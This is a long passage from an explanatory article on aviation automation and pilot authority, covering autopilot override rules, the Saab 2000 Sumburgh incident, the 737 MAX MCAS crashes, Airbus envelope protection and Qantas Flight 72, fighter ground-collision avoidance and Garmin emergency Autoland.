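The commander pushed the column forward and selected full thrust. Full thrust raises the nose on the 737, as it does on the A300. He lowered the nose from 12° to 5°. Then the engines built up power, the autopilot disengaged and the nose rose again, even with the column fully forward. Pitch reached 44° as the aircraft stalled, and the speed fell to 82 knots. The crew regained control after the nose dropped and they reduced thrust. Nobody was hurt.

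Boeing simulated the go-around and found that the elevator was close to its nose-down limit. A stabilizer set for the intended approach speed would have left another 6.1° of elevator available. That is more than three times the 1.7° that would have been gained by using the proper go-around thrust instead of the higher thrust the crew had selected.

An alert for a sustained pitch command would probably not have sounded, because the autopilot had transferred the load to the stabilizer, as designed. The aircraft was in trim for its speed and became impossible to hold only when the crew added the thrust they needed. A stabilizer-motion alert would have given them little reason for suspicion either, since autopilots normally trim nose-up as an aircraft slows down.

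A low-speed alert fits the case better. The crew's reference speed was 129 knots. If that was 1.3 times the stalling speed, as is conventional, the 1999 trigger of 1.2 times the stalling speed would have been about 119 knots. The aircraft was losing about 1.5 knots per second, so the alert would have sounded some six seconds before the thrust levers moved. But the commander had already seen 125 knots by then, so a useful warning would have needed to come earlier.

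Even with a warning, the crew would have needed the right procedure. The airline's drills for a go-around and for an approaching stall did not mention trim, and the commander did not consider using it. The stall drill called for maximum thrust. Boeing's training manual advised nose-down trim as thrust increased, but the airline's procedures took precedence. The AAIB asked Boeing to make clear in the stall drill that pilots might need to trim forward. Boeing also planned to redefine "maximum thrust" on these older models as take-off or go-around thrust, unless the aircraft was about to hit the ground.

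The same aircraft lost its automatic thrust again on 22 October 2007. This time the speed fell only to 128 knots, and the crew used about 75% engine speed and two short applications of nose-down trim. Pitch stayed at or below 8°, but the trim was not the only reason, because the higher speed also made the recovery easier.

### Alerts that crews stop noticing

At Bournemouth, a light on the instrument panel flashed red to warn the crew that the automatic thrust had disengaged, but no sound accompanied it. The same light flashed amber whenever the speed was off target, which routinely happened for long periods as the aircraft slowed for landing. The AAIB thought crews had probably learned to filter out the light. It also cited a 2004 review by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, which reported that people were poor at detecting failures in automation that was otherwise constantly reliable, and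 that training made little difference.

To see whether the problem was common, the investigators asked Boeing 737 operators to search their flight data. In 2.5% of 2,354 flights, the warning lasted more than nine seconds. On 0.3% of flights in the study, there was both a warning this long and an uncommanded disengagement of the automatic thrust. The AAIB called this a first look. The recorders did not show when a pilot switched the automatic thrust off at the panel, so some of the disengagements may have been deliberate.

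Nine seconds is more than twice the delay that a manufacturer must assume in cruise when the aircraft has no out-of-trim alert. If crews missed such an alert as often as they missed this light, it would be hard to justify removing the delay from the test for aircraft that have one. However, this light was especially poor. In its 1999 draft, the FAA asked for both a sound and a visual caution. The circular calls for a clear and unambiguous alert, normally a caution or warning.

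The alert threshold must give crews enough time to act without producing nuisance alerts. An autopilot may hold a large correction for a few seconds in a gust or while the flaps move, and if an alert went off each time, pilots would learn to ignore it. A longer delay avoids these alerts but leaves crews less time when the problem is real. The 1999 draft also warned of alerts "rippling", when one problem sets off several alerts and the most important is hard to pick out. Ice could produce an out-of-trim alert, a low-speed alert and a stall warning within seconds. Each calls for a different first action, and in the Bournemouth incident the stall warning drill did not cover trim.

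Some systems put an aircraft out of trim on purpose. An autopilot may trim nose-up before an automatic landing to help with the flare, when the nose is raised just before touchdown. Other systems hold rudder to align the aircraft with the runway or compensate for a failed engine, and some move the stabilizer as speed changes. The FAA does not ask for an out-of-trim alert in these cases, but it wants the crew to be able to see, where appropriate, that the function is working. This exemption avoids a warning on every automatic landing, but a pilot who takes over just before touchdown may have to push against nose-up trim with no out-of-trim alert.

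## Aircraft and systems the rule does not reach

An airliner certified before the 2006 rule can keep its original autopilot for as long as it flies, unless an authority issues an airworthiness directive. A Saab 2000 with an autopilot from 1994 nearly hit the sea off Shetland in 2014. The rule covers only the flight guidance system, although other automatic functions can move the same control surfaces. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the function that pushed the nose down was not part of the autopilot.

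### Changes to older designs

When a company changes a certified aircraft, § 21.101 of the FAA's regulations, known as the changed product rule, determines which edition of the design rules applies. The changed aircraft must normally meet the rules in force on the date of the application. But the company may use an earlier edition if the change is not "significant", or if meeting the latest requirement would be impractical. The earlier edition must be one the FAA considers adequate, and it cannot predate the aircraft's original certification.

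When the FAA proposed the new rule in 2004, it explained in the Federal Register that a change is significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the design and certification of the aircraft as a whole. Adding automatic landing to an aircraft that never had it is significant, but replacing an old analogue autopilot with a digital one is not, because the original assumptions still hold. A company could put a new digital autopilot into an airliner from 1985 and certify it under the rules of 1985, which did not mention overrides. If the same autopilot came with large new displays and a flight management system, the FAA might class the whole upgrade as significant, and the 2006 rule would then apply to the autopilot too.

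The rule's limited reach spares owners the cost of recertifying an aircraft every time they replace old equipment, but it is poorly matched to the hazard. What happens when a pilot pushes against an autopilot depends largely on the autopilot's logic, which is probably cheapest to correct when the autopilot is being replaced.

A company making a significant change can still argue that compliance is impractical, for instance because it would cost more than the safety benefit justifies. The FAA decides this separately for each requirement, so it could excuse an aircraft from the override paragraph and hold it to the rest. The agency also used this exception to leave changed aircraft out of its cost estimates. It assumed that companies would comply only where the benefits outweighed the costs, so including those aircraft could not change the result. The estimates therefore don't show how many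 older aircraft would get a better autopilot.

The rule applied only to new designs and some design changes, although the magazine Flight International reported shortly before it took effect that business jets already in operation had two weeks to comply. The FAA surveyed aircraft from seven manufacturers in the lead-up to the rule and found that many airliners already in service had some protection. If force on the column did not disengage the autopilot, either the trim switches did or a cutout responded when the pilot opposed the trim. The survey did not include the Saab 2000 or the Fokker 70 and 100.

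### The Saab 2000 near Sumburgh

The Saab 2000 is a Swedish turboprop with up to 53 seats. Authorities certified it in 1994 against European rules from 1989 and American ones from 1990. The AAIB's *Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016) identified three features of its autopilot that were dangerous in combination:

- Force on the column moved the elevator but did not disengage the autopilot.
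- The autopilot could trim against the pilot.
- The main trim switches on the control wheels did nothing while the autopilot was on.

On the evening of 15 December 2014, G-LGNO was approaching Sumburgh in Shetland with 30 passengers and three crew. The commander saw a storm cell just beyond the airport on the weather radar, abandoned the approach and turned south at 2,000 feet, with the autopilot holding that altitude. Lightning struck the aircraft at 19:10:20, and he began pulling on the column. He expected the strike to disconnect the autopilot, but it stayed on. His airline had trained him for a disconnection on the older Saab 340, in an exercise where lightning knocked out both generators.

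The aircraft climbed as he pulled, and the autopilot trimmed nose-down to return to 2,000 feet. The co-pilot pulled as well, and both pilots said they also pressed the trim switches. Overpowering the autopilot's pitch motor took about 25 pounds on top of the normal column force. By the time the aircraft reached 4,000 feet, about two and a half minutes after the strike, they were pulling with more than 80 pounds and the column was almost fully back.

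On this aircraft the stabilizer is fixed, and the trim system moves the elevator without moving the column. The elevator's position is the sum of the column and trim commands. At 270 knots, pulling the column fully back commands 6.4° of nose-up elevator, but full nose-down trim commands 10° the other way, so the elevator stays 3.6° nose-down. The column has less effect at higher speeds, so the pilots lost authority as the aircraft accelerated, while the autopilot could still use the same range of trim.

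| Point in the descent | Altitude | Rate of descent |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the climb, trim almost fully nose-down | 4,000 ft | None |
| Autopilot disengages | 3,600 ft | 4,250 ft/min |
| Five seconds later | 2,800 ft | 6,800 ft/min |
| Fastest descent | 1,600 ft | 9,500 ft/min |
| Lowest point | About 1,100 ft | None |

At its fastest, the aircraft was ten seconds from the sea. Its nose dropped to 19° below the horizon and its speed reached 330 knots, 80 above the limit and faster than Saab had flown the type in its certification tests. The autopilot disengaged because one of the air data computers briefly sent it bad data. This fault may have lasted only a tenth of a second, but without it the autopilot would have stayed on until the nose was 17° down. The trim switches then worked and the aircraft began to recover. The crew diverted to Aberdeen and landed safely.

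The pilots had plenty of indications. A "P" and an "R" flashed on their displays to show that the aircraft was out of trim in pitch and roll. After ten seconds of sustained force, an amber caution and a single chime followed. The commander did not know what the "P" meant and did not remember any caution. The letters "AP" appeared on the displays whether the autopilot was on or off, changing only from green to white. Both pilots later recalled hearing the autopilot's disconnection alarm when the lightning struck, but the flight recorder shows that the autopilot remained engaged.

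### How other airliners compared

The AAIB surveyed 22 airliner types and found that only the Saab 2000 still had all three features.

| Aircraft | Force on the column or sidestick | Trim switches with the autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320, A330, A350, A380 | Disengages autopilot | Not used in normal flight |
| Boeing 777, 787 | Disengages autopilot | No effect |
| Boeing 737 Next Generation, built from 2015 | Disengages autopilot | Disengage autopilot |
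| Boeing 747, 757, 767, one autopilot on | Moves elevator; autopilot cannot trim against it | Disengage autopilot |
| Fokker 70 and 100, modified | Moves elevator; alert sounds | Disengage autopilot |
| Saab 340 | Moves elevator; caution appears | Disengage autopilot |
| Saab 2000 in 2014 | Moves elevator; caution appears | No effect |

Manufacturers added some of these protections without being ordered to. ATR fitted force sensors to its turboprops from 1993, after crews had overridden the autopilot on approach and found the column getting heavier. Boeing changed new 737s in January 2015 because pilots did not always notice that pushing on the controls had put the autopilot into control wheel steering.

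The Dutch authority had to order a modification to the Fokkers. In November 2000, ice jammed the elevator of a Fokker 100 approaching Paris. The crew freed the controls, but the autopilot was re-engaged without either pilot noticing. It trimmed nose-up while they pushed forward, and the commander had the cabin crew move passengers to the front of the aircraft to help lower the nose. He regained control only when he tried the manual trim wheel, which disengaged the autopilot. By July 2006 the authority knew of at least ten events in which Fokker crews had overpowered an autopilot they had not switched off. The modification it ordered made the trim switches disengage the autopilot after 1.5 seconds, and airlines had 36 months to install it. Fokker had received no further reports of such events by April 2015.

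The American rule did not apply to the Fokkers, which were already in service. The Dutch authority issued its directive two months after the rule took effect, following ten warnings.

### Whether to modify the Saab

Nobody could explain why Saab's autopilot disabled the trim switches. Saab told the AAIB that its autopilot supplier had made the decision, but the supplier said it was Saab's. Neither company had documents about it, and the Saab engineers involved had retired.

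Saab opposed a change, arguing that letting the trim switches disengage the autopilot would cause more accidental disengagements, and that a crew this disoriented might have done worse without the autopilot. Sweden's accident investigators (SHK, 2016) objected more broadly in comments appended to the British report. They said that the aircraft had behaved as designed, that the crew had missed or misunderstood numerous warnings, and that the remedy was training. They called modifying a whole fleet "a very invasive measure" and disproportionate to this incident.

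The point about training has some merit, since a pilot who knew the system could have ended the episode by pressing one button. The airline added the scenario to its simulator sessions. But the AAIB doubted that such training changes how people behave under stress, and it cited a simulator experiment with 28 pilots. Of the half who flew through windshear, 57% failed to notice a landing gear alarm, while everyone in the calmer group heard it. The experiment was small, but a crew overriding an autopilot is likely to be under stress, as the windshear group was.

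The AAIB calculated that a disconnect triggered by 25 pounds of force would have operated about 20 seconds after the lightning, at around 2,200 feet, and concluded that this would have prevented the loss of control. Saab's suggestion that a disconnection could have made things worse is hard to support, because the flight controls had no fault and the aircraft recovered once the autopilot was off.

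Its case for a trim-switch disconnect is less certain because it relies on the pilots' memory of pressing the switches. They misremembered the alarm, and the cockpit voice recording no longer existed. The AAIB also warned that pilots under stress may not think of trimming. One of its two examples, a Cessna jet that landed at Edinburgh at 193 knots in 2008, is inconclusive because nobody knows whether the commander used the trim switches.

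The Saab would probably have needed a redesign to meet the 2006 rule. The FAA told the AAIB that the aircraft would not meet paragraph (l), because its trim could oppose the pilot until the pilot's inputs had no effect. EASA said it could not tell without a detailed analysis and tests.

### What the authorities did

The AAIB made five recommendations. Its follow-up document, the AAIB's *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO*, records the replies up to July 2024.

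| Recommendation | Response | AAIB's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EASA should have the Saab 2000 modified | Judged a force disconnect disproportionate in 2017 | Closed, partially adequate |
| EASA should review other types | Found one more, the British BAe 146 | Closed, adequate |
| FAA should review other types | Found none besides the Saab | Closed, adequate |
| FAA should accept only designs that disengage under force and do not trim against the pilot | Revised its guidance on trim | Open, partially adequate |
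| EASA should do the same | Revised its guidance on trim but still accepts alerts | Open, not adequate |

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2018-0240* (2018) eventually required every Saab 2000 to have new wiring so that the main trim switches disengage the autopilot. Airlines had 3,000 flight hours or 24 months to comply, whichever came first, with a final date of November 2020. Saab designed the modification despite its earlier objections, and nobody commented on the draft. Force on the column still does not disengage the autopilot, so the remedy EASA chose would have helped this crew only if they really had pressed the switches.

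The FAA wrote in December 2016 that it believed every airliner autopilot in the American fleet except the Saab's met the latest requirements. That may have been true of the American fleet, but it was not true of older airliners worldwide. In February 2022 the British authority also ordered a trim-switch disconnect for the BAe 146, to prevent what it called a potential unsafe condition.

The dispute over guidance concerns future designs. The FAA's advice that automatic trim should not run against the pilot originally covered only autopilots that disengage when the pilot applies force to the controls. The agency said it had inadvertently left out those that stay engaged. EASA extended its own guidance to cover them in December 2020, but it still allows a manufacturer to rely on an alert and a crew procedure if the alert comes early enough and is hard to miss. The AAIB objected that this exception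 could allow another autopilot like the Saab's, and saw no technical need for the exception.

In 2017 the FAA declined to make a force disconnect the only acceptable design, partly because one might not be feasible on older aircraft. But in June 2024 it told the AAIB that it had adopted the recommendation in its final text. The AAIB kept the recommendation open until it could see whether the wording ruled out opposing trim regardless of any alert. The revision has since come into use as the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), which keeps the original circular's date.

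### Automatic functions outside the autopilot

Paragraph (l) covers "the autopilot", one part of the flight guidance system. During the rulemaking, one commenter worried that autopilot parts that stay connected to the controls after disengagement could jam them. The FAA replied in the Federal Register that anything still attached when the system is not in use counts as part of the primary flight controls. Other sections govern those controls, chiefly § 25.671 on control systems and § 25.1309 on system safety.

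Airliners also have functions that move control surfaces while a pilot is flying by hand. Some damp the yawing of the tail, and others trim the stabilizer as speed changes. The 737 MAX had one called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made the nose rise too easily at high angles of attack. MCAS compensated by moving the stabilizer nose-down, and it worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. It ran on the same flight control computers as the autopilot, but the autopilot rule did not apply to it.

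The relevant rule was § 25.672, which covers stability augmentation and other automatic systems that an aircraft needs to meet the handling requirements. Pilots had to be able to counter a failure initially without exceptional skill or strength, and the rule let the manufacturer choose whether they would do this by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way. On the 737, two cutout switches beside the trim wheels disconnected the electric trim, including MCAS.

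### The two 737 MAX accidents

Earlier 737s had a column cutout of the kind the NTSB described after Nagoya, so pulling back on the column stopped nose-down electric trim. Boeing had MCAS bypass this cutout because MCAS was meant to act when a pilot was pulling back at a high angle of attack. The pilot could still interrupt MCAS with the switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them if the angle of attack still appeared too high.

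MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21° too high after take-off from Jakarta. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly countered it with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to offset it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The day before, a different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and reached Jakarta.

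Before the left angle-of-attack sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, Boeing and the FAA had reminded crews about the stabilizer trim cutout switches. The pilots used the switches, but at high speed the load on the stabilizer made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. After someone restored the electric trim, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the total for the two 737 MAX crashes to 346.

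Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and counter unwanted trim within about four seconds. The NTSB pointed out in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabilizer without reproducing the sensor failure that led to the movement on the accident flights. That failure also set off a stall warning and disagreements between the instruments, and the pilots had to find the trim problem among these alerts. Before the Lion Air crash, the crew manual did not describe MCAS.

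### The 2020 redesign

The FAA ordered new software in November 2020, before the MAX returned to service.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack data | One sensor | Two sensors; MCAS is disabled for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| Repetition | Could activate again and again | Once for each high angle-of-attack event |
| Authority | Up to 2.5° of stabilizer each time, with no effective limit on the total | Limited so that pilots can control pitch with the column alone |

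Comparing the sensors would very probably have kept MCAS from activating on either accident flight, because their readings differed by far more than 5.5°. The limit on authority protects against failures that the comparison misses. This limit is also close to what paragraph (l) requires of an autopilot, since a pilot can keep control by pulling back, without first working out which system is moving the stabilizer.

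Extending paragraph (l) to every automatic function might not have produced this design. In the 2004 proposal, which the AAIB quotes, the FAA said that officials should evaluate compliance with the paragraph under normal conditions, and a failed sensor is not a normal condition. With a working sensor, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer once near a stall and moved it back as the angle of attack fell. A test pilot pulling against it might have found nothing hazardous. To catch the problem, officials would have needed an override test with the sensor giving false readings, repeated until the control column could no longer counter the stabilizer. Such a test would probably have prevented both accidents, though nobody can know whether Boeing and the FAA would have thought to run it.

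The changed product rule mattered for the MAX, but retrofit did not, because the aircraft entered service only in 2017. Boeing certified it as a change to a type first approved in 1967, and the FAA let it keep older requirements in some areas, including crew alerting. No one can say whether modern alerts would have led either crew to the right switches in time.

### Later law and rules

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that operates a safety-critical function, or changes an airliner's flight path or speed, without a command from the crew. This covers functions like MCAS, whatever they are called. The Act also called for safety assessments of significant design changes to use realistic pilot response times, and directed the FAA to begin rewriting its process for approving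 changed designs. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 asked for a further change to § 21.101, so that the FAA could excuse a significant change as impractical only after inviting public comment.

The FAA revised its system safety rules in August 2024. For new designs, § 25.1309 now explicitly requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. This would affect a function that depends on one sensor only if the manufacturer recognises that the failure could be catastrophic. Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS activation as less severe because it assumed the crew would respond in time. The revised § 25.671 also requires an indication to the crew when the main flight controls are near the limit of their authority. A pilot in the Saab commander's position, with the column nearly on its stop, would get a warning about the controls themselves.

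None of these changes gives pilots a general right to overpower automatic trim, and paragraph (l) in the eCFR still applies only to the autopilot. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, has called for crews to be able to override any automatic trim input by hand and for clear alerts when the trim is abnormal.

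## Flight controls designed to limit or replace the pilot

Under IFALPA's proposal, a pilot could always override automatic trim. But since the A320 of 1988, Airbus has designed its fly-by-wire airliners to limit what the pilot can do. In normal operation, a pilot who pulls the sidestick of an A320 or A330 all the way back should not be able to stall the aircraft, because the flight control computers stop the nose from rising too far. Some military jets and small aircraft also have systems that take over from the pilot when the pilot is about to hit the ground or has stopped responding.

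### Hard and soft limits

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move the elevators and other surfaces. Designers can program those computers to limit, for example, bank, angle of attack and load factor. Load factor is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight, and equals 1 g in steady level flight.

The pilot cannot exceed a hard limit while the flight computers are using their normal set of rules, called normal law. A soft limit resists the pilot, who can still exceed it by pushing or pulling harder. The Airbus A330 is a standard example of an aircraft with hard limits, and the Boeing 777 is a standard example of one with soft limits.

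| | Airbus A330, normal law | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Full back sidestick holds the highest permitted angle | Column gets heavier as speed falls; pilot can still stall the aircraft |
| Bank | Stops at 67° | Beyond about 35°, the wheel pushes back; pilot can hold a steeper bank |
| Load factor | Stops at 2.5 g with flaps up | No fixed stop |

The A330's bank and load limits are related because a level turn at a bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is about 2.5 g at 67°.

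*In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, explains when the A330's limits stop working. After certain failures, the computers switch to alternate law, a control mode that lacks some protections, including the one against a high angle of attack. After further failures, they switch to direct law, which has no protections and makes the control surfaces follow the pilot's controls. A pilot can change the law by switching off computers or sensors, but not by pulling harder on the controls.

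Boeing's design philosophy for the 777 made the pilot the final authority over the aircraft's operation. Its approach resembles a force disconnect, since both treat a strong push or pull on the controls as deliberate.

### How regulators allow a hard limit

The FAA wrote its ordinary rules on stalling for aircraft that a pilot can stall. When a design has unusual features that the existing rules do not adequately cover, the agency issues special conditions, which bind that type like any other rule. One set, signed on 30 March 2006, replaced several of the ordinary requirements for an aircraft whose flight controls impose a hard limit on angle of attack. It ends on the same page of the Federal Register where the new autopilot rule begins.

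These conditions regulate how the limit behaves:

- The pilot must always be able to reduce the angle of attack by using the controls in the usual way.
- Nothing about the aircraft's behaviour may deter a pilot from holding the control against its stop.
- The aircraft must not approach the limit much more slowly than a conventional airliner could.
- The protection must not impede recovery from windshear or harm control in expected turbulence.
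- Alpha floor, the automatic thrust increase that made matters worse at Nagoya, must not trigger at normal landing speeds.

A pilot at the highest permitted angle of attack therefore cannot raise it further but can always lower the nose. This makes a hard limit much less restrictive than the trim at Nagoya, which took away the pilots' ability to lower the nose when they needed to. The protection still depends on the accuracy of the computers' angle-of-attack information.

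### The arguments for and against

Airbus's case starts from the claim that a frightened pilot may pull too hard. The crash of Air France Flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, supports this claim. Ice blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected and the co-pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. He kept pulling for most of the descent, and all 228 people aboard died. But the loss of airspeed data had also put the aircraft into alternate law, which removed the hard limit that might have prevented the stall. The accident is good evidence that pilots need protection, but it also shows that they may lose that protection when the sensors fail.

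The next claim is that a pilot has nothing to gain beyond the limits. This is nearly always true of angle of attack, because a stalled wing produces less lift. Airbus adds that a hard limit lets pilots use more of the aircraft's performance. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back at once, without judging how close the wing is to stalling.

The claim is weaker for load factor. The design rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, so one designed for 2.5 g should survive about 3.75 g, perhaps with damage. A pilot diving towards the ground might accept that damage. The height needed to pull out of a dive is roughly:

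height = V² × (1 − cos γ) ÷ [g × (n − 1)]

V is speed, γ is the dive angle, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load factor. At 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) in a 30° dive, the aircraft needs about 1,200 feet to pull out at 2.5 g and about 700 feet at 3.5 g.

In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific near San Francisco. The crew recovered and no one died, but loads of around 5 g badly damaged the tail. If the flight controls had imposed a hard limit of 2.5 g, the aircraft would have lost more height in the pull-out. However, it had first rolled over after losing power on one engine, and a hard limit on bank might well have prevented the dive.

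Charles Billings, a physician and former NASA scientist, objected to hard limits on other grounds. In *Aviation Automation* (1997) and earlier work, he argued that pilots must be in command because they bear responsibility for the flight, and he was wary of limits that could deny them the aircraft's full capability in an emergency. Pilots' associations have made similar arguments. Designers choose the limits years in advance, and the pilot may be the only person who knows that an unusual situation calls for exceeding them.

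This argument needs evidence that pilots rescue flights when systems fail. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of the FAA and the industry, studied how pilots mitigate risk, but it also examined errors in manual flying. Pilots rarely exceed the limits of the flight envelope in ordinary rescues, so a good record of handling failures is not by itself evidence against hard limits. The best test of the argument is a case in which the envelope protection itself fails.

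### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people aboard. One of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply speed, altitude, angle of attack and other data, began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took control. He briefly engaged the second autopilot, then switched it off because the speed readings on his display were unreliable.

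Two minutes after the trouble began, the flight control computers pitched the nose down. The captain pulled back immediately, but at first the aircraft did not respond. It happened again less than three minutes later.

| | First pitch-down | Second pitch-down |
|---|---|---|
| Local time | 12:42:27 | 12:45:08 |
| Lowest pitch | 8.4° nose-down | About 3.5° nose-down |
| Time the sidestick had no effect on pitch | About 1.8 seconds | About 2.8 seconds |
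| Height lost | 690 feet in 23 seconds | 400 feet in 15 seconds |

At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. The first pitch-down threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt into the ceiling, including many of the more than 60 passengers who were seated with their belts undone. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and the captain flew the rest of the way by hand.

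MCAS on the 737 MAX relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, but the A330 compared three. The ATSB worked out how false data from a single unit could still get through:

1. The computers normally used the average of the first two readings. If either differed too much from the middle of the three values, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average without checking it against the third reading.
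3. The first unit sent one false spike that started the hold, and another that was present when it ended. The spike read 50.6° and the second unit's correct value was about 2.3°, so the average was about 26°.
4. The computers treated 26° as a dangerously high angle and moved the elevators 10° to lower the nose.

The false value of 26° was high enough to activate the protection against a high angle of attack. An average above 30° would have switched the aircraft to alternate law and removed that protection.

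That protection supplied only 4° of the elevator movement. The other 6° came from a function that counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and also operates in alternate law. The aircraft probably switched to alternate law partway through the second pitch-down, leaving only this function to move the elevators. Removing the hard limit would therefore have weakened the first pitch-down but would not have prevented either one.

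It is also unclear whether a soft limit would have prevented many of the injuries. The captain reacted quickly, but the elevators had already moved, and unbelted passengers left their seats almost at once. An override might have shortened the dive, but it could also have made the recovery rougher. The ATSB noted that a surprised pilot might pull too hard, and it praised the captain for a prompt input of the right size.

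The crew could have prevented the first pitch-down by switching off the air data part of the faulty unit within two minutes. The bureau thought it unreasonable to expect this, because they received no instruction to do it and had no reason to suspect the flight controls. Airbus soon gave pilots a procedure. When another Qantas A330 had the same fault that December, its crew switched off the unit's air data part 28 seconds after the fault began, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

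As a second safeguard, below 500 feet the protection acted only after a high angle of attack had persisted for two seconds, and the computers rejected any unit whose reading stayed wrong for more than one second. The function that supplied the other 6° did not operate at landing speeds. In Airbus's simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing. The ATSB therefore thought an outcome worse than Flight 72's was very unlikely.

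It also found that the flaw was rare enough to meet the certification standard. Flight 72 was the only such case in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a failure with effects this serious. But one event is a weak basis for an estimate, and the true rate could be above the limit.

Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings jump about. According to the ATSB (2011) record of the safety issue, the redesign is meant to stop incorrect data from any one unit affecting the result. Airbus did not give pilots a way to overpower the computers. Qantas had an interim version of the redesign on all its A330s by November 2009.

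A fix for one faulty unit does not protect against two that fail in the same way. When Airbus designed the A330, it recognised that two matching false readings would outvote a correct one, but judged this extremely improbable. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321, a related type, as it climbed out of Bilbao. The protection pushed the nose down and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots could level off by pulling on the sidestick, but had to keep pulling until they switched off air data units to force the aircraft into alternate law. This incident is better evidence than Flight 72 for giving pilots a simple way to turn off the limits, because the fault lasted long enough for the crew to use one.

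### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The strongest evidence for letting a system act against or without the pilot comes from fighter jets. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond to a warning, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot.

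*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the Air Force's magazine, describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His aircraft fell from more than three miles high to below 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when it recovered. His instructor could not tell whether the student or the system had pulled up until the cockpit recording showed which it was. An override could not have helped the student because he was in no condition to use it.

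Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that pilots can override the system. Auto GCAS needs no action from the pilot to recover the aircraft, so it can save a pilot who is unconscious. Pilots can also add to the recovery, as one student did after regaining consciousness during the pull-up and pulling harder.

Shapiro lists three requirements for the system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's flying, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots deliberately fly low, dive at targets and stay close to other aircraft. A system that pulled up too early could ruin an attack or cause a collision, so Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment. Its developers reported 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure.

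Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The company's figure is probably out of date, because its page describes the system's introduction on the F-35 in June 2019 as a future event. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch still said "at least" 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language report on Israel's plan to fit the system to its F-16s. The US Navy is also about to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

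These counts come from the organisations that built or use the system, and they do not include unwanted pull-ups in service. Still, there are good reasons to believe the saves were real. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and a recording can show whether a pilot was responding before the system acted. The results do not transfer directly to airliners, whose pilots rarely lose consciousness from high g and have a colleague beside them.

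### Emergency autoland

Garmin's Autoland takes over an entire flight. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. When Garmin introduced the system in 2019, it said a pilot could cancel it with the autopilot disconnect switch or the autopilot key on the control panel.

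Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had fitted it with Autoland in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine. The two pilots were the only people aboard, and neither was incapacitated.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) printed the operator's account. The aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and landing systems engaged automatically. The pilots were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the aircraft had lost pressure. They decided to leave the system on and monitor it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

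Another reason the operator gave was the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems, which the pilots could only accept or cancel as a whole. While the systems were on, an automated voice falsely told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. One pilot made a few radio calls through what sounded like an oxygen mask, but the tower treated the aircraft as having no radio and closed the airport to other traffic. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quoted the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control.

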